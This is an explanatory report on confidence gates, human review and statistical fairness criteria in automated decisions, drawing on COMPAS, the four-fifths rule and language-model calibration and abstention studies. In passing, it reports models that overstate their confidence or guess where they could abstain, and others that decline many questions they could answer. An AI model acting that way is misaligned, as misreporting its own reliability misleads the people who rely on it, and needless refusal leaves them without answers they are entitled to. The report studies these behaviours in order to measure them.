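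Under deferral, most cases never reach the second layer. Suppose the model's verdict is wrong for 1,000 of the 10,000 applications, 400 of them among the 8,200 automated cases and 600 among the 1,800 deferred ones, and that the office has enough staff to review every deferred case. If reviewers catch 80% of the 600 errors, 120 remain. If they also wrongly overturn 2% of the 1,200 correct verdicts, they add 24 errors. The total is 144 wrong decisions in 1,800, which is the 8% used for h above. Including the 400 errors that nobody reviewed, 5.4% of all applications are decided wrongly, and even perfect reviewers could not reduce this below 4%.

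If the model's verdict sways these reviewers so that they catch only half of the 600, their error rate rises from 8% to 18%. The sum c + h is then 0.23, so the confidence threshold should be 77% instead of 87%. If an office measures h on files without the model's verdict but then shows reviewers the verdict, it will pay them to review cases between 77% and 87% confidence that the model would, on average, decide at lower cost alone.

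## Theory of fairness thresholds

An office can set its confidence threshold correctly and still make most of its mistakes about one group of people. A fairness test is supposed to reveal this, but the office first has to choose which numbers to compare. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) lists eleven comparisons that researchers have proposed. Most of the debate is about four of them, and a model usually cannot pass all four.

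### Four ways to compare groups

The debate grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both sides' figures were correct.

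ProPublica's criterion was equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. The false negative rate is the share of true cases that the model misses. The moral concern is that people who behaved the same way should face the same risk of a mistake, whatever their group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, give the corresponding condition for scores: among people who reoffend, the average score should be the same in each group, and likewise among people who don't. The philosophers Deborah Hellman and David Gray Grant have defended criteria of this kind.

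Northpointe's criterion was equal false discovery rates, meaning that a flag is equally likely to be wrong in every group. Calibration within groups extends this idea to every score. In each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.30 should be true cases. This matters to the person who reads the score, because if 0.30 meant 20% for one group and 40% for another, a caseworker would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently. Flores and colleagues defended COMPAS on this ground, and Hedden argues that calibration is the only criterion on his list that fairness might require.

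Calibrated scores can still produce unequal false discovery rates. Suppose a model flags everyone above 0.50, and the flagged people in one group all score 0.90 while those in the other all score 0.60. If the scores are calibrated, 10% of the flags are wrong in the first group and 40% in the second.

The fourth criterion, equal selection rates, requires the model to flag or select the same share of each group. It concerns how a benefit or burden is distributed, whatever the reasons for individual decisions. Chouldechova considers it well suited to employment and university admissions, where the law may require it, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Hedden objects that even a model that made no mistakes would fail this test whenever base rates differ. A practical advantage of the test is that it can be applied without knowing the correct answers. For example, an employer can calculate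 selection rates from a list of applicants, but will never learn how well the people it rejected would have done the job.

### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova's proof uses only the definitions of the error rates. Among N people, a share p are true cases, and the model catches pN × (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. If FDR is the false discovery rate, there are FDR / (1 − FDR) wrong flags for every right one. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who are not true cases gives the false positive rate:

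```
FPR = [p / (1 - p)] × [FDR / (1 - FDR)] × (1 - FNR)
```

If two groups have the same false discovery rate and the same false negative rate, their false positive rates can be equal only if their base rates are also equal, or if the model never flags anyone wrongly or catches nobody.

Suppose 40% of applications from younger people contain errors, against 20% from older people. In both groups, 80% of flags are correct and the model misses 30% of the applications with errors. Among 1,000 younger applicants, the model correctly flags 280 of the 400 whose applications contain errors and wrongly flags 70 of the 600 whose applications are correct, a false positive rate of 11.7%. Among 1,000 older applicants, it correctly flags 140 of the 200 with errors and wrongly flags 35 of the 800 without, a rate of 4.4%. A younger person who filled in the form correctly is therefore more than twice as likely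 to have the payment withheld as an older person who did so.

The office can make the false positive rates equal, but then it has to give up one of the other two equalities. Each row below is consistent with the formula, and each cell gives the younger group's rate first.

| Equal in both groups | False positive rate | False negative rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDR and FNR | 11.7% / 4.4% | 30% / 30% | 20% / 20% |
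| FPR and FNR | 7.5% / 7.5% | 30% / 30% | 14% / 30% |
| FPR and FDR | 4.4% / 4.4% | 74% / 30% | 20% / 20% |

In the second row, a flag on an older applicant is more than twice as likely to be wrong. In the third row, the office misses almost three quarters of the younger applicants' errors.

The same formula explains most of the COMPAS dispute. In the data Chouldechova analysed on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. The formula's first factor is therefore 1.04 for black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If the ratings had been equally reliable for both groups, with equal false negative rates, the false positive rate would have been 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The ratio ProPublica found was higher because the tool also missed a larger share of the white defendants who reoffended.

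Kleinberg and colleagues prove the general result for scores. No method can achieve calibration within groups and equal average scores for both kinds of people unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The core of the argument is short. Let x be the average score of correct applications and y the average score of applications with errors, with both averages the same in each group. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p:

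```
p × y + (1 - p) × x = p,   so   x / (1 - y) = p / (1 - p)
```

The right-hand side is 2/3 for the younger applicants and 1/4 for the older ones, so the same x and y cannot satisfy the equation for both groups unless x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. For example, if applications with errors have an average score of 0.70 in each group, correct applications must average 0.20 among the younger applicants and 0.075 among the older ones. The argument applies however the scores were produced, so caseworkers who estimated the probabilities themselves would face the same conflict.

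The recorded base rates may be wrong. Suppose 40% of applications in both groups contain errors, but caseworkers in the past checked younger people's files closely and found every error, while they found only half the errors in older people's files. The records would then show 40% and 20%, as in the example. Of the 800 older applicants recorded as having no errors, 200 would have undetected errors, and some of the flags counted as wrong would be right. Reoffending data has a similar weakness because it usually records arrests, not offences. A fairness test that uses such records partly measures how closely officials watched each group in the past.

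### Is calibration enough?

Hedden responds to the conflict by arguing that most of the criteria were never requirements of fairness. In a simplified version of his example, a hundred people stand in each of two rooms, and everyone holds a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. In room A, half of the coins have a 90% chance and half have a 10% chance. In room B, the chances are 60% and 40%. A model reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. Half of the coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal, but the false positive rate and the false discovery rate are both 10% in room A and 40% in room B. The model uses the best possible information about each coin and ignores the room, so it is hard to see whom it treats unfairly. Hedden's own version violates every criterion on his list except calibration.

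According to a reply to Hedden summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, his argument does not apply to most machine learning systems in use. One difference is that the label in Hedden's example contains everything there is to know about the coin, while a benefits model has only what the office records. If those records describe salaried employees in detail and people with several casual jobs poorly, the higher error rate in the second group results from the office's choices about what to collect.

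Researchers also disagree about whether fairness requires calibration. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* notes that people do not consider a lack of calibration unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and finds no good reason to judge algorithms differently. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, describe one case in which a lack of calibration between groups is unfair and another in which it is not. They argue that its fairness depends on how the scores affect the interests of people in each group.

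Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, questions what calibration offers an individual, since everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose 30% of applicants who score 0.30 have made errors, in both the younger and older age groups. If a quarter of the people with that score are self-employed, the error rate could be 45% for the self-employed and 25% for everyone else. A self-employed older woman's score would then be calibrated for her age group but far too low for the self-employed. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every possible group, so an office that tests for calibration by age has assumed that age is the grouping that matters. Hu argues that the other criteria have the same problem when people use them to support claims about fairness to individuals.

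Calibration is also a weak test. An office could give every younger applicant a score of 0.40 and every older applicant 0.20, and these scores would be perfectly calibrated within both groups even though they judge each person by age alone. Most developers will also pass the test without trying. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) shows that ordinary training, with no attention to fairness, often produces calibration within groups. The closer the scores come to the best possible ones, the more strongly they violate equal selection rates and equal error rates.

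An office might try to keep its scores calibrated and equalise only one error rate. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss et al., 2017) shows that this is possible, but no better than randomising some of an existing model's predictions. In the example above, correct applications have an average score of 0.20 among younger applicants and 0.075 among older applicants. To raise the average for older applicants to 0.20 and keep the scores calibrated, the office would have to lower the average for older applicants with errors from 0.70 to 0.20. Older applicants' scores would then give no information about which applications contain errors. The groups would be equal on this measure, but no younger applicant would be better off.

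### What an office can do about the conflict

Most organisations do not need exact equality, so a natural proposal is to meet every criterion approximately. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this does not remove the conflict: the closer a model comes to satisfying all three of their conditions, the closer it must be to equal base rates or perfect prediction. With base rates of 11% and 9%, the conflict is too small to matter. With 40% and 20%, it is large, but a generous fairness threshold can hide it. Suppose the model has these rates for the two groups:

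| | Younger | Older | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 9% | 6% | 3 |
| False negative rate | 35% | 25% | 10 |
| False discovery rate | 17% | 24% | 7 |

This model would pass a rule that allows gaps of up to ten percentage points on each of the three measures, even though younger people with correct applications would be one and a half times as likely as older ones to have their payments withheld. A limit in percentage points allows large ratios when the rates are low, as false positive rates often are, so the office also has to decide whether to limit the difference or the ratio.

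A second approach is to choose the criterion according to the harm that errors cause. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes that practitioners have to make this choice for each domain, as Amsterdam did when it piloted a model for screening welfare applications. If a flag stops a payment, errors harm people with correct applications, which suggests using the false positive rate. If a flag brings help, errors harm the people the model misses, which suggests using the false negative rate. Chouldechova's example of the second case is a risk score that American federal courts use to direct support to people on supervision. If an inspector visits the home of everyone the model flags, the false discovery rate is also relevant, since it is the share of those visits that were unjustified.

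Chouldechova shows that if everyone with a flag receives one penalty and everyone else a lighter one, the average difference in penalty between innocent people in the two groups equals the difference between the penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. In the first row of the earlier table, the false positive rates differ by 7.3 percentage points. If a flag delays payment by three weeks, younger people with correct applications wait on average about a day and a half longer than older people with correct applications. That average includes many people who do not wait at all and a few who wait three weeks and may miss their rent.

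This calculation leads to a third approach, which is to change the intervention instead of the score. If the office texts flagged applicants to ask for the missing document and the delay is two days, the average difference falls from a day and a half to about three and a half hours, with no change to the model or its error rates. The office could also narrow the gap in base rates, for example by rewriting a question that many younger applicants misunderstand. If their base rate fell from 40% to 25%, with flags as reliable as before and the same share of errors missed, their false positive rate would fall from 11.7% to 5.8%. Either change probably helps applicants more than moving from one row of the table to another, but a fairness test applied only to the model would not detect the first.

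### The four-fifths rule

The best-known fairness threshold applies to selection rates and comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Four US federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department, adopted the guidelines in 1978. Under the guidelines, the agencies generally treat an impact ratio below four fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact.

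A hiring procedure that fails the test is not automatically unlawful. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a practice that looks neutral can be illegal because of its effects, even without intent to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate impact. According to National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026), once a claimant shows that a particular practice causes such an effect, the employer can defend it as job-related and necessary for the business. The claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. The ratio was meant to prompt further inquiry, but a software team that releases any model with a ratio above 0.80 treats it as the final check.

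The rule is losing federal support. Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability, and the EEOC has stopped pursuing such claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026). The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded on 9 June that the EEOC's interpretations, including the 1978 guidelines, "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII". NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) reports that the federal personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its regulations, effective 31 July. On 16 October the EEOC sent the White House office that reviews regulations a final rule rescinding the interpretive parts of its version of the guidelines, the version that matters most to private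 employers. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) lists final action as planned for November 2026 and the rescission as planned to take effect in January 2027.

None of this changes Title VII, so private claimants can still sue over disparate impact, and state regulators can still act under their own laws. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former leaders of the agencies object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. A separate EEOC proposal may have a larger practical effect. It would end the duty to keep data on selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity, and employers cannot calculate an impact ratio without such data.

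The rule also has a statistical weakness because it takes no account of the number of people involved. Suppose an employer selects 10 of 50 applicants from one group and 14 of 50 from another. The selection rates are 20% and 28%, a ratio of 0.71, so the employer fails. If one job had gone to someone from the first group instead of the second, the ratio would have been 0.85 and the employer would have passed. Even if every applicant had the same 24% chance of selection, a gap of at least four people in either direction would appear about four times in ten, and the employer would fail the four-fifths test about half the time.

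Suppose a large employer selects 51% of 20,000 applicants from one group and 60% of 20,000 from another. The ratio of the two rates is 0.85, so the employer passes the four-fifths rule. The nine-point gap is about eighteen times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, so chance cannot explain it. The employer would have selected 1,800 more people from the first group at the second group's rate.

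The guidelines partly address both problems by allowing agencies to disregard a larger difference that rests on small numbers, and to act on a smaller one that is significant in both statistical and practical terms. A line of code that compares a ratio with 0.80 has no such exceptions. Replacing it with a significance test would cause the opposite problem, since a gap of one percentage point is statistically significant with 20,000 people in each group. Reporting the gap with its margin of error is more informative. In the small example, the true difference could plausibly lie between 25 points against the first group and 9 points in its favour, and in the large one, between 8 and 10 points against it. The small employer has learned almost nothing about its procedure and needs more data, while the large employer needs to explain its gap.

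A bad model can also satisfy the rule. In the first row of the table of trade-offs, the model clears 65% of younger and 82.5% of older applicants for payment, a ratio of 0.79, which fails. In the third row, the model misses 74% of the younger group's errors but passes with a ratio of 0.95.

### How a confidence gate can widen the gap

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that when a model is less accurate for one group, a confidence gate often widens the accuracy gap between groups. They tested two ways of measuring confidence on five datasets in which models tend to rely on a misleading clue. In a set of chest X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors usually treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients, who have fluid but no tube. The other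 datasets concerned hair colour in photographs, toxic comments, waterbirds against different backgrounds, and whether one sentence follows from another.

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the gate became stricter, but the accuracy of the group that started lowest rose steadily on only one. On the hair-colour photographs, this group's accuracy fell. The more confident the model was about people in the group, the more likely it was to be wrong. On the X-rays, comments and birds, the group's accuracy sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. On the sentence pairs, it rose steadily from 65% with no gate to 75% when the model decided half of all cases. But the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

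To see why, give each decision a margin, which is the model's confidence with a plus sign if the decision is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. A gate removes the cases with margins near zero. What remains is one tail of confident right decisions and another of confident wrong ones, and accuracy after the gate depends on the relative size of the two tails. Suppose the margins in two groups follow bell curves of the same width. The model is right in 90% of cases in the first group, so most of that curve lies above zero. It is right in only 40% of cases in the second, so most of that curve lies below. A gate at one standard deviation removes the middle of both:

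| | Accuracy without a gate | Accuracy with the gate | Share decided automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 90% | 98% | 62% |
| Second group | 40% | 32% | 33% |

Jones and colleagues prove that, for a wide family of symmetric curves, a stricter confidence threshold always raises accuracy that starts above 50% and always lowers accuracy that starts below it. A model that someone would release could plausibly have 40% accuracy within one of the study's groups, because each group is defined by both the misleading clue and the correct answer. One such group is patients with fluid and no tube. In the benefits office, the equivalent would be younger people with correct applications. Accuracy within that group is 1 minus its false positive rate, so the study is in effect about the error rates that ProPublica compared.

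They also compared each gate with an imaginary one that makes the same numbers of right and wrong decisions but spreads them across groups at random. The real gates did substantially worse for the worst group. A real gate can do at least as well at every setting only if borderline cases, those with margins close to zero, are common enough in the worst group. For example, if that group's error rate is three times that of the others, borderline cases must be at least three times as common in it. Otherwise even a slightly stricter gate removes too few of the group's mistakes. In their simulations, models rarely met this condition.

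Jones and colleagues tested a remedy that changes how the model is trained, before any gate is added. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, while group distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss of the group that is currently doing worst. The resulting models had similar accuracy across groups, and the worst group's accuracy then rose consistently as the gate became stricter, although small gaps remained on the bird and X-ray datasets. The method requires data on each person's group during training, but not when the model is in use. An office that cannot collect this data for the whole training set could at least collect it for a test sample and measure each group's accuracy with the gate on.

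Setting a separate confidence threshold for each group is a weaker remedy. It helps when high-confidence decisions about a group are more accurate than other decisions about that group, since the office then only has to find the right level. In the second group above, a stricter threshold makes the automated decisions less accurate, so no threshold would solve the problem and the office would have to send the whole group to human review.

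### A fair model in an unfair pipeline

The gate in the last example also sends two thirds of the second group to human review, compared with just over a third of the first. Jones and colleagues leave unequal coverage to future research, but for applicants it means a longer wait. Hedden notes that a predictive algorithm can be perfectly fair while the people who use its predictions act unfairly. An office therefore cannot show that applicants get equal treatment from the whole process by testing the model alone.

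Suppose the benefits office receives 1,000 correct applications from younger people and 1,000 from older people. The model wrongly withholds payment from 2% of each group without human review, so it passes a test of equal false positive rates. It defers 30% of the younger applicants and 10% of the older ones to reviewers, who wrongly refuse 10% of the younger applicants they see and 5% of the older ones.

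| Correct applications | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly withheld by the model | 20 | 20 |
| Deferred to a reviewer | 300 | 100 |
| Wrongly refused by the reviewer | 30 | 5 |
| Total wrong decisions | 50 (5%) | 25 (2.5%) |
| Average extra wait, if review takes three weeks | 6.3 days | 2.1 days |

The younger applicants receive twice as many wrong decisions and wait three times as long. If reviewers had had the same 5% error rate for both groups, the younger applicants would have received 35 wrong decisions. So 10 of the 25 additional mistakes result from the higher deferral rate, and the other 15 from the reviewers' higher error rate. The office could reduce the deferral rate by collecting better information about younger applicants, so that the model is justifiably confident more often, and could reduce the reviewers' error rate by changing how they work.

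More deferral does not always put a group at a disadvantage. If reviewers judge younger people's files much better than the model does, deferring more of those files makes younger people wait longer but gives them more accurate decisions. An office that looks only at deferral rates might automate more of these cases to close the gap, and make outcomes worse for younger people. It needs to compare both the final error rate and the waiting time for each group.

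Override logs can help locate a problem. If flags are wrong 20% of the time in both groups, careful reviewers who see every flag should overturn about 20% of them in each group. If they instead overturn 20% of flags on older applicants and 8% on younger ones, they are probably accepting wrong flags on younger applicants. The log alone doesn't show how often flags are wrong in each group, so the office also needs to measure that separately.

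Small differences also accumulate across stages. An employer's screening software might select one group at 85% of the other group's rate, and its interviewers might then select at the same ratio among the people who remain. Each stage meets the four-fifths rule on its own, but over both stages the first group's chance of a job is about 72% of the second's, which fails the rule. A published hiring audit that covered only the software would report the 85%.

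## Tests on recorded cases and simulations

The calculations so far start from a probability that the model supplies. In the benefits office, that model is a statistical one trained on old applications. Many organisations now use a language model instead, a system trained to continue text. It can read a payslip and write a verdict, but it does not automatically produce a confidence score. The organisation has to extract one before it can set a gate, and can then use recorded cases to check how accurate the score is.

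### Four ways to get a confidence figure

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it calculates a probability for every possible next token. If the office asks for a one-word verdict, it can use that word's probability as the confidence. This takes almost no extra computation, but many companies that sell access to their models do not disclose the probabilities. The probability may also reveal little about confidence when a model writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes the verdict. *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, the study of a gate for Reddit communities, reports that confidence at the final token stayed between 0.95 and 0.99 even when the classification reversed completely.

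The second method is to ask the model for a verdict and for the probability, as a whole number from 0 to 100, that the verdict is right. This works with any model. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ConfidenceBench* that the number may partly reflect how the model follows instructions or how the prompt is worded.

The third method is to put the same question many times, with some randomness switched on, and count how often the answers agree. If 17 of 20 runs find an error in the application, the confidence is 85%. Twenty runs cost twenty times as much as one, and a model that misreads a five-week payslip the same way every time will still score 100%. Repetition does expose verdicts that depend on chance. In the Reddit study, a model judged each of 100 contested cases 1,000 times, at a low randomness setting, on whether the site's rules supported a given decision. In 44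 of the cases, the verdict was "indefensible" in more than 10% but less than 90% of the runs. A single run on those cases would have given one of two answers more or less by chance.

The fourth method uses a second model to judge the first one's output. This can catch mistakes, but if both models come from the same underlying system, they probably miss the same kinds of mistakes, and the second model will tend to approve output it would have produced itself.

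### How well stated percentages match results

Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that the neural networks of that time were often overconfident, and that dividing a network's raw scores by a single number, fitted on separate data, removed much of this overconfidence. When there are only two possible verdicts, the correction changes the stated probabilities but not the ranking of cases.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, single words from famous books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They scored the stated percentages with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting a right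 answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% gets 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that.

The Brier score depends on both how often a model is right and how well its confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. To separate these effects, the last column below gives the score for a hypothetical model that has the same accuracy and reports that accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Its confidence would be perfectly calibrated on average but would not help anyone decide which answers to check.

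| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from always stating the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The two leading models tie, but Opus 4.6 gains about twice as much from its stated percentages as Gemini 3.1 Pro does. The volunteer gains most, but this was one person with internet access and a minute per question. Sonnet 4's percentages don't help a confidence gate, and Flash-Lite's make it worse. Flash-Lite was also one of the newer Google models in the test, so an office cannot assume that an upgrade improves calibration. An office would have to repeat the test on its own files, because all of these models now have successors and questions about kiosks are very different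 from housing benefit cases.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, ran a much harder test on a more recent model. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then attempted them all. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or had no clear answer, 87 remained. The model's average stated probability was 61.7%, but it solved nine, or 10.3%.

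The model ranked the problems better than it estimated their probabilities of being solved. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. Someone with time for only 17 problems would have done well to choose the 17 rated highest, but would have been wrong to expect 13 solutions. The 71% is a rough figure because the model solved only nine problems, some of them closely linked.

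Part of the overconfidence probably comes from how the list was made. The model searched for problems on which its own estimate was high, and such a search picks up many problems whose chances it has overestimated. A confidence gate similarly selects the cases with the highest stated confidence, so a model whose errors of confidence cancel out over the whole caseload can still be overconfident about the cases that clear the gate. The office should therefore measure accuracy among the cases above the gate, which are decided automatically, as well as across all files. In the mathematics study, only one problem was rated 90% or higher, and the model failed to solve it.

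### Declining to answer

An organisation can let the model say that it does not know, and pass those cases to a human, instead of calculating a threshold. Language models often fail to say so. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares them to students who guess in a hard exam when they are unsure. A later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), argues that next-word training creates a statistical pressure towards false statements and that tests which score only accuracy reward guessing.

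If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. A developer who picks models by accuracy ranking therefore favours models that guess. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, maintains that false statements produced by guessing are avoidable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

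In 2025 few models reliably declined questions they should not have answered. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a careful respondent would decline, for instance because they rest on a false premise or leave out something essential. Larger models were hardly better. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds internal signs that reasoning models detect when a problem has no solution, although their answers do not show it. If this holds more widely, models contain the information a gate needs, but it does not reach their output.

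Newer models still often fail to abstain when they should. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether six models would decline when appropriate, using 6,069 pairs of an image and an instruction to a robot. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined 39.0% of the time. The models declined 41.3% of the time when the object in the instruction was missing from the image, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could refer to more than one object. A benefits file poses a similar problem when two documents in it could both be "the payslip for March". Higher reasoning settings again reduced abstention in GPT-5.4. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the right option from clinical multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o chose "insufficient information" in 38.2% of cases, with a mean confidence of 0.863, and GPT-5 gave a wrong answer in 80.8%.

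The most recent comparison is by Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from published Arctic research, each with the option "I abstain from answering". Each question had two versions, one with the right answer among the choices and one with a false answer in its place. Eight models answered both versions three times at high reasoning effort. When the right answer was available, GPT-5.6 Sol abstained in 0.2% of responses, the two Gemini models in about 6%, the three Claude models in 36% to 49%, and GPT-6 Astra in 63.0%.

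Removing the correct answer from the options raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for two models, Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points) and Astra (11.1 points). Astra abstained in about 74% of responses when the correct answer was missing and 63% when it was available, so nearly half of its abstentions were unnecessary by the benchmark's standard. That standard is somewhat harsh, because a model that has never come across the finding in question is right to abstain in both versions, and because software, not Arctic scientists, checked the questions and answers.

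For an office that sends cases to human review when the model abstains, the differences between models matter more than the small shift. The same instruction would send almost no cases to a human under GPT-5.6 Sol and well over half under GPT-6 Astra. An office that switched from Sol to Astra, perhaps because its supplier retired the older model, would then have to review most of its cases, even though no one had changed a rule.

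Abstention can prevent false statements, but in an office somebody would have to deal with the questions a model declines. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compares two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, that each correctly described 38.80% of the people and things in the benchmark's questions. Llama described 30.00% of them falsely, and Gemma 58.67%. Questions that Llama declined account for nearly all of the difference. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of all questions.

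### Replaying a gate on past decisions

Good confidence figures do not guarantee that the model and the reviewers together will make good decisions. The cheapest way to estimate their combined result is a replay. The organisation collects past cases for which it has the model's score, the decision a human made at the time, and the correct answer. It uses some of these cases to set the confidence threshold and the rest to test it. In the test, the replay uses the model's decision for each case that meets the threshold and the recorded human decision for the others. The organisation then counts the errors.

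Suppose the benefits office finds the decisions caseworkers made on 10,000 old applications in their ordinary work, before anyone checked the files in full. The caseworkers were wrong in 800 cases. With the 87% gate, the model decides 8,200 applications and gets 400 wrong. The caseworkers' old decisions on the other 1,800 contain 144 errors, so the replay predicts 544 errors instead of 800, with 82% less review work.

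The best-known replay of this kind tested CoDoC, a system that Dvijotham and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC uses the three items above to learn which scores from a diagnostic model it should rely on and which should send the case to clinicians. It does not need the medical images or any change to the model. On recorded cases from breast cancer screening in Britain, where two readers examine each scan and a further opinion settles disagreements, CoDoC cut false positives by 25% with no increase in missed cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial models, so the benefit depended on the model even within one task. The clinicians had made their decisions before CoDoC existed, and the researchers asked for further validation.

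### A gate for Reddit communities

*Escaping the Agreement Trap* set its community-level gate using 109,186 past Reddit decisions, with 270 communities large enough to assess. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, audited each decision against the rules. A community passed if the auditor found support in the rules for at least 90% of its decisions, and if the rules would equally have supported the opposite decision in at most 15%. The communities that passed accounted for 78.6% of decisions. The auditor classified 2.72% of these decisions as indefensible, compared with 5.66% before the gate.

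A fall from 5.66% to 2.72% is a 52% reduction, though the study describes it as a 64.9% reduction in risk. The larger figure seems to account for the gate also automating fewer decisions. Out of every 100 decisions, 5.66 would be automated and indefensible without the gate and about 2.1 with it, a fall of 62%. The other indefensible decisions go to the review queue, where by the same arithmetic about one in six of the model's proposals would be indefensible.

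"Indefensible" is also the auditing model's own label. The evidence that the auditor agrees with people is a correlation of 0.66 with the ratings 121 respondents gave to 30 cases. The audited model looks much worse when compared with moderators' actual decisions. In a random sample from 398 communities, it missed many posts that moderators had removed, and the auditor classed 79.8% of those misses as defensible. The researchers conclude that agreement with moderators is a poor measure, since written rules often allow either decision. That may be true of many posts, but moderators also enforce unwritten norms, and a community that cares about those norms would regard some of the "defensible" decisions as mistakes.

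A small community can meet the 90% requirement by chance. With 25 audited decisions, it can have two indefensible ones and still pass. If 15% of all its decisions were indefensible, it would pass about one time in four. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same decisions they used to report the results, so results on new decisions would probably be somewhat worse.

The ambiguity limit mostly determined which communities passed the gate. Raising the required share of defensible decisions from 85% to 90% changed nothing, because the communities it would have excluded were already over the 15% limit on ambiguity. In a separate test, the researchers audited 37,286 decisions from the community r/AskReddit three times, giving the rules in a different level of detail each time. Ambiguity was 18.2% with rule titles only, 8.8% with short descriptions and 7.4% with the full text, while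 the share of defensible decisions barely changed (97.4% to 98.1%). On the same decisions, the community would fail the gate with titles alone and pass it with descriptions. The result of this type of gate therefore depends on how the rules are written as much as on the model. A benefits office may be able to automate more decisions, without a better model, by writing down how caseworkers should treat five-week payslips.

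### Eleven insurance appeals

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) presents a system for appeals against a health insurer's refusal to authorise treatment. The system splits each decision into steps, one of which challenges the provisional verdict. The last step sets the level of human control for the case. Clear cases go through with a 10% chance of a later spot check, while doubtful ones wait for a human. Seck compared the system with two simpler ways of prompting a language model, neither of which could refer a case to a human.

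The published scores are 10 of 11 correct for Seck's system and 6 and 5 for the alternatives, but the case-by-case results in the same paper add up to 9, 5 and 4. The paper also reports that five cases skipped mandatory review, but its results show only four, because the fifth was held for a human. The system decided all four correctly, and both of its errors were among the seven cases that were held.

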